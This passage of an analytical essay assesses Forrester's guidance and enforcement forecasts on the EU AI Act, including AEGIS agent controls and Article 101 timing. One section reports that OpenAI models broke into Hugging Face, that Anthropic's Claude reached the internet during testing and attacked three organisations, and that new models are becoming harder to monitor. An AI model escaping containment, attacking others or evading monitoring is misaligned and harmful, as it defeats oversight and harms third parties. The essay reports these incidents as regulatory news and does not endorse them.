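The same post compares SB 53 with Colorado's law on consequential decisions and Texas's law on harmful uses, and tells companies that operate across state lines to monitor each law. In May 2026 Valente cited more than 1,100 state bills introduced in 2025 and said a federal effort to override state laws had added legal uncertainty. The number of bills is a poor measure of a company's workload, since most never become law. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* disputes that state laws form a dire "patchwork" and describes them as a useful starting point.

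Valente advises companies to list their controls (the specific things they do to manage risk) and match each one to all the rules it helps satisfy, rather than assess every law separately. For example, a record of how a system reached its decisions might count towards the AI Act, a state law and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Forrester sells clients a "crosswalk" that does the matching.

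In posts from 2025, Iannopollo goes further and treats the EU Act itself as a base for trustworthy AI everywhere. That makes sense for a multinational with high-risk uses in Europe, because it has to meet the requirements eventually and its inventory and supplier checks will be useful elsewhere.

A lender that operates only in Ohio would gain much less. The Act does not apply to it, and American states have mostly regulated other things. Loeb & Loeb's examples include requirements for notices about algorithmic pricing and labels for digital performers. A company would not find these requirements by working through the EU's four risk tiers. Colorado's rules on "high-risk" decisions came closest to the European approach, but MultiState's *California Writes the Playbook for AI Regulation* noted in autumn 2025 that no other state had followed Colorado.

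The postponement weakens the argument further. A company with little European business would be using unfinished standards to prepare for requirements that apply in December 2027 at the earliest, while it already has to comply with American laws. Forrester's security analysts offered such a company a better base in October 2025, when they advised readers to "anchor strategy in NIST and ISO" and to add the EU Act for more specific needs. NIST is the American standards agency, and its AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary.

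### Extending the programme to AI agents

Forrester's advice to start with NIST and ISO comes from its work on AEGIS, its framework for agents. The framework has 39 controls in six areas, including governance, identity and data security. All 39 refer to the NIST framework and the ISO standard, and 29 also refer to the AI Act.

The Act has no separate tier for agents, so an agent that helps decide who gets a loan is part of a high-risk system. Forrester's *The AEGIS Framework* recommends that every agent have an accountable human owner and an entry in a catalogue that extends the inventory from step 1. It also recommends detailed logs of an agent's actions, which can help a deployer meet its duties to monitor a high-risk system and keep records. To support human oversight, it recommends rules that can pause an agent and send a decision to a person.

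A match between a control and an article does not prove compliance, however. Forrester notes that different frameworks use the same words in different contexts. Its mapping most often cites Articles 13, 16 to 18 and 25. Apart from Article 25, which covers responsibilities along the supply chain, these mainly set out what providers of high-risk systems must do, such as write instructions, manage quality and keep documents. A bank that only deploys such a system should start with the deployers' duties in Article 26 and then see which AEGIS controls help.

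Forrester's January 2026 definition of responsible AI also includes regulatory risk management, which it places under "accountability", and human oversight, which it places under "trustworthiness". In March, Forrester added that software should record in real time what an agent changes, which data it uses and who is accountable.

The bank has to update its fundamental rights assessment when the facts in it change, and live records would help it notice those changes sooner. Suppose the bank replaces the payslip reader with an agent that can look for missing information, and the agent starts consulting a database that the assessment didn't cover. An annual review might find the new database months later, whereas a log with an alert could show it the same day.

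## Forrester's forecasts of enforcement and what happened

Every autumn Forrester publishes "Predictions", a set of reports about the year ahead, some of which have covered AI rules. The most specific forecast was that a provider of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model would receive the first AI Act fine between August and December 2025. No such fine came, and the European Commission had no power to impose one until August 2026.

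### How the Predictions work

The full reports are for clients, and each covers a region or a subject. *Predictions 2024* (Bieler, 2023), written with the help of five contributors, presented five forecasts for Europe. Forrester later releases a few forecasts from each report in a free blog post, often with a press release.

A typical Forrester forecast is one unhedged sentence about the next twelve months, followed by a paragraph of reasons and some advice. In its public posts on AI rules, Forrester gives no probabilities for these forecasts, so a manager deciding how much to spend on preparing for an event can't tell whether Forrester thought it almost certain or only a little more likely than not. Still, a forecast with a number or a closing date can be proved wrong, unlike most business commentary about trends.

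### 2024: compliance spending and a fine for an app

Forrester published its first forecast about the Act on 25 October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the text. *Predictions 2024* for Europe said, "Fifty percent of large European firms will proactively invest in AI compliance", and Forrester (2023) used the same claim as the headline of its press release. The investment could go on technology, staff or outside help. Forrester advised firms to start at once because the law was complex, had global implications and carried financial risk. It expected enforcement to begin in 2025, but enforcement began in August 2026.

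The forecast is hard to score because Forrester set no minimum for "proactively invest". A bank that hired a compliance team would count, but so might one that paid a lawyer for a day's advice. If such small spending counts, the forecast may well have come true. Forrester's figure from November 2026, that 42% of AI decision-makers had governance in their official AI strategy, doesn't show whether it did. The figure comes from a different question asked two years later, and a company can spend money on compliance without mentioning governance in its strategy.

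The other forecast for 2024 is easier to check. The security and risk edition of Forrester's *Predictions 2024* said, "An app using ChatGPT will be fined for its handling of PII" (personally identifiable information). Infosecurity Magazine attributed the forecast to Alla Valente, the analyst who follows supplier risk. Any such fine would have come under privacy law, since the AI Act was not yet in force when Forrester wrote.

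Regulators were already investigating OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Forrester argued that OpenAI had the money and technical skill to defend itself, but that small companies building apps on ChatGPT probably did not. It therefore expected one of those companies to be fined first, and told clients to find the apps that could put them at risk.

Italy's fine against OpenAI in December 2024 doesn't fulfil the forecast, whatever the courts decide about the fine. The case concerned ChatGPT and personal data, and the fine came within the year, but the forecast was about a third-party app. If anything, the case counts against Forrester's reasoning, since the regulator went after OpenAI, the large company that made the model and the one Forrester had named as better able to protect itself.

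### 2025: the first AI Act fine

A year later Forrester made a similar forecast about the AI Act itself. Forrester (2024), a press release of 22 October, said that in 2025 a GPAI provider would receive the first fine under the Act, with the AI Office and data protection authorities "joining forces". Forrester's *Predictions 2025* post on Europe narrowed the period to August to December.

Forrester based its forecast on the Act's timetable. The duties of GPAI providers would start in August 2025, and Forrester believed that regulators could act against violations from the same month and would not "wait long" to do so. The duties it had in mind included disclosing training sources and sharing model evaluation results.

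The mistake is the belief that the duties and the power to punish would start together. Article 113 sets the dates on which different parts of the Act apply. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces the original wording, under which the chapter on penalties applies from 2 August 2025 "with the exception of Article 101", the provision that lets the Commission fine GPAI providers. Article 101 therefore falls under the Act's general date, a year later.

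| Part of the Act | What it contains | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter V | Duties of GPAI providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Chapter XII, apart from Article 101 | Other penalties, including those that member states set | 2 August 2025 |
| Chapter IX, apart from Article 78 | Powers to investigate and enforce | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 101 | Commission fines on GPAI providers | 2 August 2026 |

The European Commission also describes the twelve months from August 2025, on its service desk, as a period in which providers of the most advanced models had to comply before its enforcement powers began. Soares (2026) likewise writes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could not investigate any GPAI provider, order corrective measures or impose fines until August 2026. A faster regulator would therefore not have changed how Forrester's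 forecast turned out.

The exception was already in the Act when Forrester made its forecast, and the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* keeps it, so the AI Omnibus doesn't explain the error. The exception is easy to overlook. On artificialintelligenceact.eu, a widely used reference site, a label above Article 101 still gives August 2025 as the article's starting date. But Forrester had noticed the equivalent gap for banned practices. It wrote in the same post that private parties, "but not regulators", could begin to enforce the bans from February 2025.

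Forrester was also wrong about who would enforce the rules. It expected national data protection authorities to act against GPAI providers alongside the AI Office, but the AI Office has sole authority to enforce the GPAI rules, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). A data protection authority can still fine a model's maker for breaking privacy law, as Italy's did, but that isn't an AI Act fine.

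Fines for banned practices are separate because national authorities handle most of them. The provisions on national penalties applied from August 2025. In theory, a member state that had named its authority and passed its penalty law on time might have tried to fine a company for a banned practice such as emotion recognition at work. If that company also made a GPAI model, the fine would have matched Forrester's headline, but not for the reasons Forrester gave. It is doubtful that a member state could have imposed such a fine, because the chapter on enforcement powers did not yet apply and the European Commission dates enforcement of the bans from August 2026.

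### Enforcement by December 2026

Since enforcement started in August 2026, the AI Office has been responsible for model providers and for enforcing the rules on banned practices and transparency for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces those rules for the EU's own institutions.

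The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. Companies that build AI systems on somebody else's model can use one of these channels to report the model's provider. This could help some of Forrester's clients, who previously could do little to pressure an uncooperative supplier except threaten to switch to another.

The office has few people for the job. The unit that evaluates models has 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports both the office and the national authorities.

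The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent requests for information to GPAI providers. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* puts the number of recipients at more than 30. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Commission also calls its technical discussions with providers the "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for when talks are not enough. This is another reason to doubt that it would have hurried to fine anyone in 2025, even if it had had the power.

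The most serious cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission demanded information from both companies, according to the dpa-AFX news report *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

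The Commission asked more questions in November. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That month, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell published an open letter to EU leaders. They asked the Commission to follow its questions with every further step the law allows, from evaluating the models to fines and removal from the market.

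Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent "requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

It is unclear whether the Commission would win. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree on this. The difficulty is that the Act has an exemption for research, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

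The Commission also has a simpler ground for a fine if a company handles the inquiry badly. Under Article 101, it can fine a GPAI provider for ignoring a request for information, for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, or for refusing access to a model for an evaluation. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have done any of this, but in such a case the Commission would avoid most of the argument about research.

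As of 6 December 2026, no fine under the AI Act appears to have become public, from the Commission or a national authority. This is less certain for the 27 member states than for the Commission, because a small national fine could go unnoticed abroad. Some national authorities have been active. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced that Denmark's digital agency had finished its first inspections of businesses for banned practices, including in telemarketing.

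The Commission is very unlikely to fine a company before the end of the year, because it must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. If OpenAI or Anthropic eventually pays the first fine, Forrester will have correctly predicted the kind of company but been wrong about the date by more than a year. It will also have been only partly right about the cause. Forrester mentioned model testing, but its main examples were about disclosure, and the Commission is now asking why AI agents attacked other organisations.

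### 2026: adoption, training and simpler laws

The forecasts for 2026 are mostly about how companies would respond to the rules. The European edition of Forrester's *Predictions 2026* says that European firms "will lag their US counterparts by 10%" on most uses of generative AI in full production. Forrester gives three causes: AI companies usually launch products in the United States first, European firms have less mature AI skills, and the EU has tighter regulations.

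If 40% of American companies have a generative AI system fully at work in customer service, a lag of 10% could mean that 36% of European companies do (a tenth fewer) or that 30% do (ten percentage points fewer). A general survey of AI adoption can't establish which meaning is right, or whether Forrester was correct on either, because such surveys often count a company in which a few employees use a chatbot, while Forrester's claim is about finished systems for each particular use. Company size also matters, because small European firms could be ahead of small American ones while large European firms trail, and Forrester sells mainly to large firms.

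Even if the lag were confirmed, it would be weak evidence about the effect of regulation. Forrester expected the United Kingdom to escape it because the country has lighter rules and no language gap. If British firms kept pace with American ones, nobody could tell how much was due to the rules and how much to the English language.

Forrester emphasizes regulation more in its press release than in the post. The release omits the 10% figure and the order of product launches, and puts tighter EU rules ahead of weaker AI capabilities. Forrester also claims there that political tensions and new laws, including the AI Act, will "prohibit European enterprises from experimenting with high-risk use cases". This is wrong about the Act, which permits high-risk uses and exempts most testing. Some companies may have put off projects out of caution about duties originally due to start in 2026, but those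 duties would not have prohibited the projects.

The AI edition of Forrester's *Predictions 2026* says that 30% of large enterprises will make AI training compulsory to increase adoption and reduce risk. It cites a survey in which 21% of AI decision-makers named employees' experience and readiness as a barrier. Forrester doesn't say how many companies already required training, or whether a course for one department would count.

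The 30% forecast looks modest for companies under the AI Act. Their literacy duty doesn't require a compulsory course, but a course is an obvious way for a large employer to show that it has done something. But the forecast isn't limited to Europe, and American companies with no European business have no such duty. The year isn't quite over, so neither the training forecast nor the adoption forecast can be judged yet.

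Forrester also predicted that the EU's effort to simplify its laws would not save large companies money, since their own duties would stay the same, and that smaller suppliers would gain less than they hoped, because their large customers would keep sending them long questionnaires. Forrester was writing about the rules on sustainability reporting, privacy and data sharing. The first forecast applies poorly to the AI Omnibus, which postponed duties for large companies as well as small ones. The second applies rather well to AI, because a bank that must eventually answer for its loan-scoring system will question a small software supplier even if the law gives that supplier some relief.

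The other forecast was that the British government's lack of interest in binding AI regulation and its partnerships with American AI companies would erode citizens' trust. A fall in trust would be easy enough to measure but hard to attribute to AI policy, since much else a government does also affects trust.

### The advice attached to the failed forecast

Forrester forecast a fine in 2025 and then recommended setting up a process for vetting the providers of generative AI models. A client that did so early that year was well prepared when the GPAI duties began in August, and had a year's practice by the time the AI Office started sending questions. No fine came in 2025, however, so a client that had told its board to expect one would have had to explain why the forecast was wrong.

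Forrester's advice to vet providers was stronger than the reason it gave. It warned that a provider without the right evidence could expose itself, "and potentially your company", to investigations and fines. But Article 101 fines apply to GPAI providers, and a customer isn't liable for its supplier's breach merely because it uses the model. The customer can still break other parts of the Act through its own conduct, and a poor supplier makes that more likely.

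The customer's more direct risk is losing the model. Besides imposing fines, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If that happened to the language model that reads payslips in the bank's loan-scoring system, the provider would bear the penalty, but the bank would have loan applications it could no longer process. The bank would need to know which of its products contained the model and what could replace it. It would have needed the same information if the first fine had come in 2025.
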